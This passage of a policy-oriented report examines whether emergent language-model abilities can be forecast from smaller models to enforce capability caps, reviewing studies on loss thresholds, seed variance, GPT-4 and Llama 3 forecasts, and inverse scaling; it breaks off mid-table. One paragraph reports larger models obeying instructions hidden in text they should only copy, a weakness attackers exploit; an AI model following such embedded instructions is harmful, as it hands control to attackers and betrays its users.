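Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide a better test in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, because they measured performance at many points. They trained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and they tested a checkpoint of each about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam test C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the school mathematics test GSM8K. On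 these, models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

For the two exam tests, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with measures that change gradually. The probability of the correct answer also stayed at chance until about the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this didn't show the models knew more. A model that knows nothing and picks one of four answers with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). If it learns to give each answer 25%, its score falls to 0.75, although it still knows nothing. Before the threshold, the scores of Du and colleagues' models had not fallen below 0.75. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to make some jumps disappear, so part of the smooth progress they saw may also have come from models spreading their guesses more evenly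 without knowing more.

If an ability has a threshold in loss, a developer can use a scaling law to estimate how much compute it takes to reach it. Under the first hypothetical law in the previous section, reaching a loss of 2.2 takes about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Reaching 2.15 would take twice as much, so a small error in the threshold changes the estimate a lot. The developer must also already know the threshold, and Du and colleagues found theirs only by training models past it. A developer who knew the threshold for school mathematics would still not know the one for hacking.

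A regulator also can't write a loss of 2.2 into a rule, because losses are not directly comparable between companies that train on different text. Even models with the same loss on the same text may still differ in ability. The survey by Berti and colleagues describes an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who continued training a Llama 2 model on Basque. When they mixed in 20% English, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice tests jumped by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000. The version trained on Basque alone never made this jump, although both versions predicted Basque text about equally well.

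One explanation for thresholds is that models have limited capacity and use it where it reduces loss the most. In an experiment described by Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share, models memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Once the share or the model was large enough, models began to learn the facts, and loss changed as abruptly as accuracy. The same may apply to dangerous knowledge, which probably makes up a tiny share of most training data. If so, a small model's ignorance of a dangerous subject would be poor evidence that a large model trained on the same text would also be ignorant of it.

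### Chance differences between training runs

Most scaling studies train one model at each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds that differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes random features of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. In one experiment, they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the 200 runs split into a cluster that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

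As the models grew, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually. But the most common result jumped once successful runs outnumbered failed ones. A researcher who trained one model at each size could therefore see either a sudden leap or steady progress, depending on the random seeds. No models below a minimum size succeeded. Some runs succeeded just above that size, but most did so only at much larger sizes.

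Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters in real language models. Training many from scratch would have cost too much, so they took small Qwen2.5 models, scrambled their final layers and retrained them 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mix, the runs of the 500-million-parameter model fell into two clusters. The models in one cluster failed even to answer in the multiple-choice format. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format every time. The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy, so they are hard to explain as an effect of scoring. The loss on ordinary training text showed no clusters, so developers could not use the quantity they forecast best to tell which kind of model they had.

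The Qwen experiment mostly shows models relearning an answer format, which is very different from acquiring a complex new skill. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary pretraining. It examines openly available Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never learned it, and the others learned it at widely varying points in training. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

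Baherwani and colleagues also examined the models' attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to draw on. Before the jump, each head spread its attention almost evenly. Just afterwards, certain heads focused on exactly the tokens the task required. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump, that checkpoint gained most of the ability. This is good evidence of a real change inside the model, at least for simple tasks like these.

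An internal change of this kind can also serve as a warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* describes 30 small models with identical settings, so a forecast based on size alone would predict the same timing for all of them. In each run, one kind of attention head formed before the model could continue repeated patterns. The order in which the runs formed these heads almost perfectly matched the order in which they gained the ability. The typical warning was 975 training steps, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

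The method works only if someone already knows the mechanism behind the ability, and partial knowledge can mislead. In an artificial language where the early-warning head was useful for other reasons, the head formed in all ten runs where the ability could not develop. A rule that used more of the mechanism raised no false alarms. Nobody understands the mechanism behind an ability such as planning a cyberattack this well.

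If chance matters this much in large models too, a forecast for a single run has to be a probability. Suppose one in ten models of a given size would acquire a forbidden ability. A developer who trained five trial models of that size would have a 59% chance of finding that none had it. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%, the developer would need about 300 trial runs, none of which produced the ability. No company could afford this near the frontier, and any trial model that acquired the ability would itself break the cap. However, Zhao and colleagues and Baherwani and colleagues both found that larger models succeed more reliably, so chance may matter mainly near the size at which an ability first becomes possible. A cap set close to the abilities of existing models could easily fall in that range.

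### Using fine-tuning to reveal an ability early

A small model that fails a test may still be close to passing it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tested this by giving small models extra training (fine-tuning) on examples of the task. The fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss, and so at an earlier stage, than models given only a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, they began to beat chance even earlier.

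Snell and colleagues treated the score as flat until the loss L falls below a threshold E, and as a rising straight line after that:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score from guessing and A is the slope. They then fitted the threshold as a function of D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

Here k, α and C are estimated from the data. Reducing D to the few examples that a prompt normally contains gives a forecast of when an ordinary model will start to succeed. The method extrapolates from models given many examples to models given only a few.

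The researchers tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the curve using only checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored barely above chance at best, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predicted loss thresholds were within 0.1 of the true values on all four benchmarks. The researchers also withheld later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. It forecast successfully with up to 4.3 times less compute than the ability needed on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA (a test of grammatical judgement) and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

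An error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which all the Llama 2 models scored close to zero. They predicted that models would begin to succeed at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, and converted this loss to a model size of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. With that conversion, an error of 0.1 would more than double the required size. They could not check the forecast because no larger model trained on the same data existed.

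A fourfold lead would be most useful during a training run, when a developer could test a checkpoint a quarter of the way through and learn whether the finished model was likely to have the ability. It is less useful for deciding whether to start a run, since new models often use much more than four times the compute of previous ones. PaLM, for example, used about eight times as much as GPT-3. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's forecasts from models trained with 1,000 times less compute, but those forecasts were for an ability that had already risen above chance.

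This method also requires the training data to stay the same. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training data. The second version reached the MMLU threshold earlier, and the method correctly predicted this, but only after they fitted it to small models from each version. They also doubt that fine-tuning on a single task will reveal abilities that combine many skills, such as those an agent needs.

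Applying the method to a dangerous ability raises another problem, because the developer must collect examples of the task and train a model to perform it. If the cap covers what a model can do after fine-tuning, a successful test would show that the small model already exceeds the cap. The developer would then have measured the ability rather than forecast it, though it would at least have done so on a smaller, cheaper model.

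### Forecasting a jump under a capability cap

Both sides of the dispute expect that a developer who watches only the final score will be surprised. They disagree about whether some other measurement would have given warning. Such a measurement is useful for a cap only if someone chose it and collected it from smaller models before the large run.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored their GPT-3 answers after other researchers had reported the jump. They estimate that BIG-Bench has about 40 possible scoring rules per task, and warn that with so many combinations some jumps will appear by chance. A researcher who tries enough rules afterwards will probably also find one that makes the scores rise smoothly. The Korean study is closer to the kind of evidence that would help a regulator, because its researchers defined the steps when they created the test, but they fitted their lines when they already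 had the large models' results.

A smooth measure also has to be converted back into the outcome that matters. Snell and colleagues note that policymakers may care about an all-or-nothing outcome, such as whether a program works. A model that completes 19 of the 20 steps in a cyberattack may do no damage. Suppose a cap forbids models that succeed at such an attack more than half the time. A model crosses the cap at about 96.6% success per step. If a developer forecasts 95% per step, give or take 2 points, the forecast for the whole attack runs from 23% to 54%, which is too wide to settle whether the run is allowed. Here the harm depends on completing every step, so the steepness that Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to the scoring rule is also present in the harm.

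Harm can also begin while the overall score still looks negligible. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 20-step task only about 1% of the time, but an attacker may be able to retry easily, and 100 independent attempts give about a 69% chance of at least one success. A skilled person could also supply the one or two steps that the model gets wrong. Neither retries nor skilled help would add much if a failed attempt alerts the defenders or uses up scarce materials. A cap based on completing a whole task would therefore have to specify how many attempts and how much human help evaluators should allow.

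## Experiments that predict a large model from smaller ones

The cleanest test of a forecasting method is to train small models, use them to predict the capabilities of a larger model trained the same way, and then train the larger model. One team controls the data, the architecture and the tests, so a wrong prediction cannot be due to differences between companies. How much a regulator can learn from a correct prediction depends on how far the team extrapolated, whether it committed to the prediction before seeing the result, and whether the small models could already do the task to some extent.

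### The GPT-4 forecasts

The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A training run of GPT-4's size costs too much to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI built training methods meant to behave the same way across a wide range of sizes. To check them, it fitted a loss law, including a term for the minimum loss, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It then used the law to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made this prediction shortly after the run started, without using any of the run's results, and it was very accurate.

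OpenAI also forecast performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It used this formula:

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve a given problem, E is the average over problems, C is training compute, and α and k are positive numbers fitted to the small models. Krajewski and colleagues later proposed a similar law, but OpenAI took the logarithm of each problem's pass rate before averaging.

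The logarithm of the pass rate shows progress that an ordinary score would miss. If one model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a larger one solves it once in 100, both will usually fail on a single try, but the natural logarithm of the pass rate has risen by 2.3. With enough attempts per problem, a forecaster can measure improvement in models that almost always fail. However, the average logarithm does not determine the ordinary score. A model that solves each of two problems 50% of the time has the same average pass rate as one that solves them 90% and 10% of the time, but converting the average logarithm back to a pass rate gives 50% for the first model and 30% for the second.

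The method also works only with pass rates above zero, so OpenAI included only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The graph in the report shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI registered these predictions before training ended, using only information available before training began, and said it would register more for future models.

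Under a cap, doing worse than predicted on easy problems is the safer kind of error. The excluded problems matter more, because a cap on a new ability may cover tasks that small models never solve in any practical number of attempts, and the method cannot predict performance on those tasks. OpenAI hypothesised that the same law holds for every problem in the set, but could not test this on the hardest ones.

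The report also describes a task on which OpenAI's smaller models got worse with size, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. In this task, called Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about a bet and judges whether taking it was the right decision. The correct answer depends on the odds, but a model can be misled by whether the bet paid off. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which performance gets worse as models get larger. Anyone who had extended the trend from the smaller models would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse than its predecessors, but it did better. Had the task measured a dangerous ability, a developer relying on that prediction would have approved the training run.

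Outsiders cannot check much of this because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data. Its graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Still, OpenAI committed to its forecasts in advance, which few later studies did.

### Model ladders and Llama 3

Bhagia and colleagues ran a more open test, using a "ladder" of small models to predict the performance of two larger ones. One target had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion and was trained on 5 trillion. Those runs took about 1.7 × 10^23 and 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The whole ladder used about 1% of the compute for the two targets, so the larger target took roughly 70 times as much compute as all the small models together.

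On four multiple-choice tests, the forecasts were within 2 points of the true accuracy for both targets. On four others, including ARC-Challenge, the average error was 6.9 points. If errors follow a bell curve and average 6.9 points in size, the model in the earlier example, with a forecast of 60%, has about a 12% chance of exceeding its 70% cap. Errors were often larger on tests whose scores fluctuated more during training. Developers can see such fluctuations in their small models, which may help them judge which forecasts to distrust.

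Bhagia and colleagues compared several forecasting methods by how well each predicted these same two models. This is a sensible way to develop a method, but it makes the best one look somewhat better than it would on a new target. Their approach also relies on multiple-choice tests. Krajewski and colleagues point out that it is not obvious what should replace the loss on the correct answer when the task is to write working code.

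Meta tried a much longer extrapolation for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the small runs trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. The flagship model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest of these runs. According to the loss law, the best split of that budget was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta chose 405 billion parameters because it had found that small departures from the best split make little difference at large budgets.

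The two-step forecast slightly underestimated the flagship's score on ARC-Challenge, the only benchmark for which Meta shows the result. The small error is less impressive than it looks, because a model about as strong as GPT-4, which scored 96.3% on this benchmark in 2023, would be near the flat top of the S-shaped curve. There, even a sizeable error in predicted loss barely changes the predicted accuracy. A benchmark on which the flagship scored 60% would have been a harder test of the forecast.

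Meta says the method lets it predict scores before pretraining begins, but it published the forecast together with the result, so readers cannot tell whether it made less accurate forecasts for other benchmarks. The fit is also awkward to check. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a re-analysis of several scaling datasets, had to use Llama 3 loss values that another group had read off the graphs in Meta's report.

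### Predicting scores directly from compute

Krajewski and colleagues made the strongest recent case for predictability in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. Three-quarters of the training text was general web data, and the rest was code and mathematics. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

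In the main test, the direct law was fitted to runs of 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then used to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 points, with 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. On LBPP, a harder programming test, the error was only 1.5 points, but the models scored so low that this was 13% of the score.

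The researchers also tried a more flexible formula that allows the trend to bend. In their comparison of four methods, this formula fitted the small runs better than the direct law did, with a typical error of 0.7 points against 1.1, but it did worse on the large runs, with an average error of 2.0 points against 1.5. The two-step methods had errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points on the large runs. A regulator should not take a curve's close fit to a developer's small models as evidence that the curve will predict the next model.

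The main law assumes 20 tokens of training text per parameter, which is close to the best split for training compute. Many released models are trained on far more text. The targets of Bhagia and colleagues had about 570 and 385 tokens per parameter, for example. Krajewski and colleagues therefore also fitted a version with separate terms for the number of parameters N and tokens D:

−log(Q) = A/N^α + B/D^β

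Its average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which were either larger than the other runs or had 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the study. This is a useful extension, though a ratio of 160 is still well below 385.

Another version predicts the chance that at least one of several attempts at a programming problem succeeds. Models trained with more compute gained more from extra attempts. The researchers fitted the formula to smaller runs with up to 32 attempts per problem, and its error on the remaining data was 2.8 points. Such a formula could help a regulator whose cap specifies how many attempts an attacker gets, although the researchers report its error only for HumanEval.

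This is good evidence that benchmark scores can be forecast under favourable conditions. The researchers left out runs that scored close to chance, and they say that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs by task. They also chose the formula after exploring their data, so the held-out runs are a weaker test than a forecast fixed before those runs took place. They report average errors but no calibrated ranges, so a developer could not use their results to calculate the chance that a model would cross a cap.

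The extrapolation also spans only a factor of 6.7 in compute. To stay within that range, a developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would need a trial run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The trial would produce one of the larger models in the world, which might itself exceed the cap.

*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) reports similar accuracy for a larger target model. Its method groups test questions by their difficulty for small models, extrapolates from the groups whose scores scale predictably, and converts the result into a forecast for the whole test. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the average error was 1.55 points and the largest was 2.68. Each small model was tested 100 times per benchmark to reduce noise. A conventional two-step method underestimated the large model's scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Like OpenAI's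 forecast, the method separates questions where small models' results help predict the large model's performance from questions where they don't.

### How small the small models can be

Lourie and colleagues are more optimistic than most about finding scaling laws in tiny models, but more pessimistic about extending them to larger ones. They tested their loss laws on a model with 268 million parameters, about eight times as many as the largest model used in the fit. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, that is roughly a 60-fold increase in compute. Besides the heavy tuning described earlier, lowering the learning rate towards the end of each run also helped, and cut the squared error on the test model by 98%.

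Such thorough tuning is practical only because the models are so small. Training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million. Larger models are also less sensitive to the choice of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

The researchers then used small models to compare two Transformer designs, one with normalisation layers before each main block and one with them after. These layers keep the numbers passing through the network in a stable range. The models with normalisation before each block did better at every size where the laws were reliable. But when the researchers extended the two curves, the design predicted to do better depended on an assumption about the minimum loss. Normalisation after each block eventually did better if each design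 had its own minimum, but not if both had the same one. The researchers could not tell from the small runs which assumption was right.

This doesn't contradict Krajewski's results, because a curve that is reliable at 6.7 times the compute can still be useless at 1,000 times. The two studies also measure different things, since Lourie and colleagues forecast loss and distrust task scores, citing earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. They would use small models mainly to decide which design is better, which requires less precision than predicting whether a finished model will exceed a limit.

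Marin's registered loss forecast for its Delphi models was accurate to within 0.2% at 300 times the compute of the largest fitted run, which used about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. But according to the Marin Community, scores on tests such as MMLU stay near chance below about 10^21 FLOP, so none of the fitted runs could show where the scores would start to rise. To forecast them, the group had to use other developers' models to work out how accuracy depends on loss. This works for MMLU because hundreds of models have been tested on it, but it doesn't work for an ability that no model yet has.

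Even loss forecasts do not always go as well as Delphi's. In 2026 Marin began training a much larger model in public, with 535 billion parameters, of which it uses about 23 billion for any one token. Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, froze a forecast of its progress on 25 August, when the run was 3.84% complete. They gave a general-purpose prediction program the results of four smaller runs and five early measurements from the large one. A month later, when the run had reached 14.61%, they compared 14 new measurements with the forecast:

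| Forecast | Information used | Average error in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Marin's scaling law | Four smaller runs | 0.058 |
| Li and Liu's program | Four smaller runs | 0.079 |
| Li and Liu's program | Four smaller runs and the start of the large run | 0.022 |

On the hypothetical test in the earlier section, an error of 0.058 near the middle of the curve would change the score by about 20 points, and an error of 0.022 by about 8. Marin's law may still do better on the final loss, since these measurements all come from early in training. The result supports making a second forecast once a run is under way, because the early measurements improved the forecast more than the choice of method did. The program's 90% range contained all 14 results, which is encouraging, but errors within a single run tend to be correlated, so this is weaker evidence than 14 separate tests would give.

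### What the forecasts have in common

The main forecasts differ greatly in how far they extrapolate and how strictly the researchers tested them. "Held-out" means the researchers already had the results of the large runs but left them out of the fit.

| Study | Forecast | Compute of target relative to small runs | Fixed in advance | Small models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4's loss | At least 10,000 times | Yes, just after the start | Does not apply |
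| OpenAI | HumanEval problems | At least 1,000 times | Yes | Yes, by selection |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Multiple-choice tests | About 70 times the whole ladder | No registered forecast | Probably, on most tests |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | ARC-Challenge | 3,800 times | No registered forecast | Very likely |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Twelve benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times | No, held-out | Yes, by 5 points or more |
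| Lourie and colleagues | Loss | About 60 times | No, held-out | Does not apply |
| Marin Community | Delphi's loss | 300 times | Yes | Does not apply |

The entries for Llama 3 and for Bhagia and colleagues are inferences. With models in the same range of compute, Krajewski's team found enough runs scoring at least 5 points above chance to fit scaling laws for ARC-Challenge and several similar tests.

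OpenAI's forecast is the only task forecast in the table that researchers fixed in advance, and it covers a selected part of one coding test. The others might have done just as well if researchers had fixed them in advance too, but there is no way to know how many failed attempts went unpublished. In every task forecast, at least some of the small models could probably already do the task. These experiments are therefore most useful for capping improvement in an existing ability, such as a higher score on a coding test that current models partly solve. They help very little with capping an ability that has not yet appeared.

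### When the recipe changes

All these studies hold the recipe fixed, which frontier developers rarely do. A better recipe can increase a run's effective compute, meaning its training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data, without changing the number of operations. Suppose a developer finds a change that doubles effective compute. Under the first hypothetical law from earlier, a run of 10^23 FLOP would reach a loss of 1.97 instead of 2.00, and its accuracy on the hypothetical test would be about 73% instead of 62.5%. A forecast based on small models trained with the old recipe would put the run under a 70% cap, but the finished model would exceed it.

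Krajewski's team tested whether the formula held for different data by training another set of models only on C4, a collection of web text. On eight general tasks, the formula fitted well only after the team estimated new coefficients, so the original forecasts did not carry over to the new data. On code and mathematics, the models scored no better than chance.

*Meta Models* contains a similar result from models trained on many different data mixes. Given records of smaller models, Li and Liu's program predicted the training curves of models with 750 million to 1 billion parameters. When the researchers did not tell the program which mix each model had used, the error rose almost eightfold. Every mix in the test had also appeared among the smaller models, so the program did not have to predict the effect of a new one.

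The obvious remedy is to train a new ladder whenever the recipe changes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer doing this. The developer tested each proposed change on a series of increasingly large models to see whether the benefit grew or shrank with size. Periodically, it combined many changes and trained the next-largest model in the series. If the result matched the projection, the new recipe became the baseline for later tests.

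Even then, small runs can differ from the large one in ways that are easy to miss. Beam's final run repeated some valuable datasets many times. A small run on the same full datasets would end before repeating any data, so it would overstate their value in the final run. The team therefore shrank the datasets for the small runs so that each run repeated its data about as many times as the final run would.

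Some changes to training also affect small and large models differently. In one experiment, Meta used the practice problems published alongside the GSM8K and MATH tests in the final stage of training. This raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's performance by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the gain for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible. A forecast based on the small model would have been too high. An improvement that helps only large models would make the forecast too low, and a developer testing it on small models would probably discard it or fail to account for it.

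A ladder can thus measure the effect of a change that the developer has already decided to make, provided the effect shows up in small models. Regulators can't use it to predict changes that nobody has thought of yet, which limits how far ahead they can forecast. A ladder also leaves out any training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Lourie and colleagues write that small experiments have "limited ability to predict large-scale outcomes" once the training data change.

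## Studies that pool results from many models

The experiments in the previous section each followed one team's models, and the researchers often set aside tasks or runs that showed no trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often a usable trend exists in the first place. They went back to a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of different sizes on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, showed smooth, predictable improvement. (Lourie also led *Small-Scale Experiments*, the later study of very small models described above.)

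A task counted as predictable if its scores stayed close to a simple curve such as

y = a × exp(cx) + b

where y is the score, x is the model's loss on a chosen sample of text, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the data. The other 28 tasks fell into five groups:

- inverse, where scores got worse as loss fell
- nonmonotonic, where scores changed direction along the way
- noisy, where scores improved but jumped around the trend
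- trendless, where scores had no clear relationship to loss
- breakthrough, where scores followed an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate

The 39% figure depends on this strict definition, which counts breakthrough tasks as failures even though most of the forecasting methods described earlier fit S-shaped curves. With data from partway up the curve, a forecaster could probably predict some breakthrough tasks well. This approach doesn't help with a task that has no trend, or one whose scores change direction beyond the largest model tested.

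### Small changes that alter the trend

To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure every model's loss on the same sample, and they have no agreed way to choose that sample. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two open collections, C4 (web text) and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4 text, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to score on HellaSwag, the common-sense test. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better at HellaSwag for a given loss.

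On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when the researchers measured loss on C4, and the C4 models looked better when they measured it on code. The models and their task scores were the same in both comparisons. A likely reason for the reversal is that RedPajama contains much more code than C4. A model trained on C4 has a high loss on code even if it handles ordinary English well, so it looks surprisingly capable for its loss.

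Trends can also change between laboratories. Magnusson and colleagues trained their own models, some of them also on C4, and tested them on ten of the same tasks as Gadre's. On CommonsenseQA, the scores of Gadre's models changed direction as loss fell, while those of Magnusson's models followed a clean curve. The two teams used different architectures, prompts and numbers of answer choices. A forecaster who applied one team's curve to the other team's models would have gotten both the shape of the trend and the scores wrong.

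Some of the differences had simpler causes that better experiments would remove. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. Lourie and colleagues set aside a test of social reasoning because an early version of the testing software contained wrong answers.

Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice. Neural networks were once notoriously difficult to train, but training became routine as researchers learned to design and tune them. The team thinks forecasting might improve in the same way. The team also relied on only two research projects, which may share biases it missed.

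### Trends that reverse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, the contest that produced the Hindsight Neglect task described earlier. The contest received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. The organisers tested the tasks on models trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, including private models that entrants could not use when designing their tasks. Human checkers agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time, so the models were not being marked wrong for correct answers. The contest shows that inverse scaling occurs in several companies' models, but it can't show how common it is.

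McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

- Larger models can lean too heavily on memorised text. When the prompt asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow", they are more likely to choose "fonder".
- They can imitate mistakes that are common in human writing, such as errors in logic.
- They can solve an easier task that resembles the real one.
- They can follow a misleading pattern in the examples in the prompt, as in Hindsight Neglect.

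The easier-task explanation also shows how a trend can reverse. In one question, the model must pick what a beagle is not a type of, "dog" or "pigeon". A small model cannot handle the format and answers at random, so it scores about 50% on questions like this. A medium-sized model can handle the format but fails to account for the "not", so it chooses "dog" and scores well below 50%. A large enough model accounts for the "not" and answers correctly.

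*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that scores on six of the eleven winning tasks fell as models got larger, then rose again once the tests included even larger models. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the trend flat or U-shaped on every task that had shown inverse scaling. A regulator extrapolating such a trend would therefore have to keep the prompt constant as well as the task.

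GPT-4 reversed some of the trends and continued others. One task tested whether models accept a valid form of argument called modus tollens. Accuracy was near 100% in small models and near 0% in most large ones, but GPT-4 scored almost perfectly. Every correct answer was "Yes", which probably exaggerated the swings. But on the memorised quotes, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. The two tasks had shown similar declines before GPT-4, so a forecaster could not have told from the direction of the trend which one would recover.

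Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In one task, the model had to copy or capitalise a sentence without obeying any instruction inside it. Models got better at this up to about 10^21 FLOP and then got worse, apparently because larger models started following the instructions. Attackers can exploit this weakness to take control of a model that reads untrusted text. A developer who extrapolated from the smallest models would have expected larger ones to be safer than they were. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports a similar decline as models reason for longer, on tasks designed to produce it.

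### Why data from before a break are not enough

A break is a point where one trend gives way to another. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that allows for any number of them. With one break, it is

y = a + bx^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is a measure of performance, such as the error rate, and x is the quantity that grows, such as compute or the amount of training data. y approaches the limit a, and b sets the height of the curve. The break happens around x = d. Before the break, c₀ sets how fast the error falls, and c₁ is the change in that rate after it. The constant f sets how gradual the break is, and smaller values make it sharper.

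When x is far below d, the final factor is close to 1 and the formula reduces to an ordinary scaling law, y = a + bx^(−c₀). This law doesn't include d or c₁, so data from this region contain almost no information about where the break is or what follows it. When x is far above d, the final factor is about (x/d)^(−c₁), and the removable error falls as x^(−(c₀ + c₁)).

How much warning a forecaster gets depends on f. Suppose c₁ is 2 and x has reached half of d. If f is 1, the removable error is already 56% below the old trend, which would be hard to miss. If f is 0.1, it is only 0.02% below, which ordinary noise would hide. When x reaches ten times d, the error is about 99% below the old trend in both cases.

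Caballero and colleagues looked for this limit in practice by training small models to add four-digit numbers. They varied the number of training examples and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each amount. The break came at around 415 examples, but they could extrapolate the curve accurately only if they included runs with at least 720. They then simulated the curve without noise, as if they had unlimited runs, and still needed data at 415 examples to extrapolate it accurately.

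On 20 language tasks, the formula extrapolated better than four simpler ones 75% of the time. But the data used for the fits generally came from around a break, so this is not evidence that the formula can predict a break in advance. A flat stretch is especially hard to interpret. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that it can mean either that performance has nearly reached its limit or that a sharp improvement is about to start.

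A cap may forbid the models that could supply data from beyond the break. Adding hints to test questions, as van Adrichem and colleagues did, might get around this problem.

### Predicting scores across developers

Pooling models from many developers gives forecasters more data points for fitting a scaling curve than any one company's models would. But developers get different results from the same compute. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) therefore predict performance from a model's general ability instead of its compute.

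They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 public models from 21 families. They then applied principal component analysis, a technique that looks for a few combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variance. Two more, which gave extra weight to reasoning and to programming, brought the total to about 97%. Ruan and colleagues treat these three combinations as dimensions of ability and connect them to compute and task scores with two equations:

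S = θ log(C) + ν

σ⁻¹(accuracy) = β·S + α

S is the model's position on the three dimensions and C is its training compute. The constants θ and ν differ between model families, while β and α differ between tasks but are the same for every family. The function σ⁻¹ turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line.

Model families differed greatly in how much ability they gained from compute. For each tenfold increase in compute, the general-ability score rose by 0.52 for Meta's Llama 2 models but by only 0.13 for its older OPT models. A regulator who chose a compute limit by studying OPT would badly underestimate what a developer could do with Llama 2's training recipe.

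To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to weaker models and used it to predict stronger ones. Their usual dividing line was 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which left 47 models for the fit and 30 for the test. They used a lower line for arithmetic, where too many of the weaker models were already nearly perfect. Four of the tasks were ones that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Taking square roots of the mean squared errors gives these typical errors on the stronger models, in percentage points:

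| Task | Forecast from compute | Forecast from ability dimensions |
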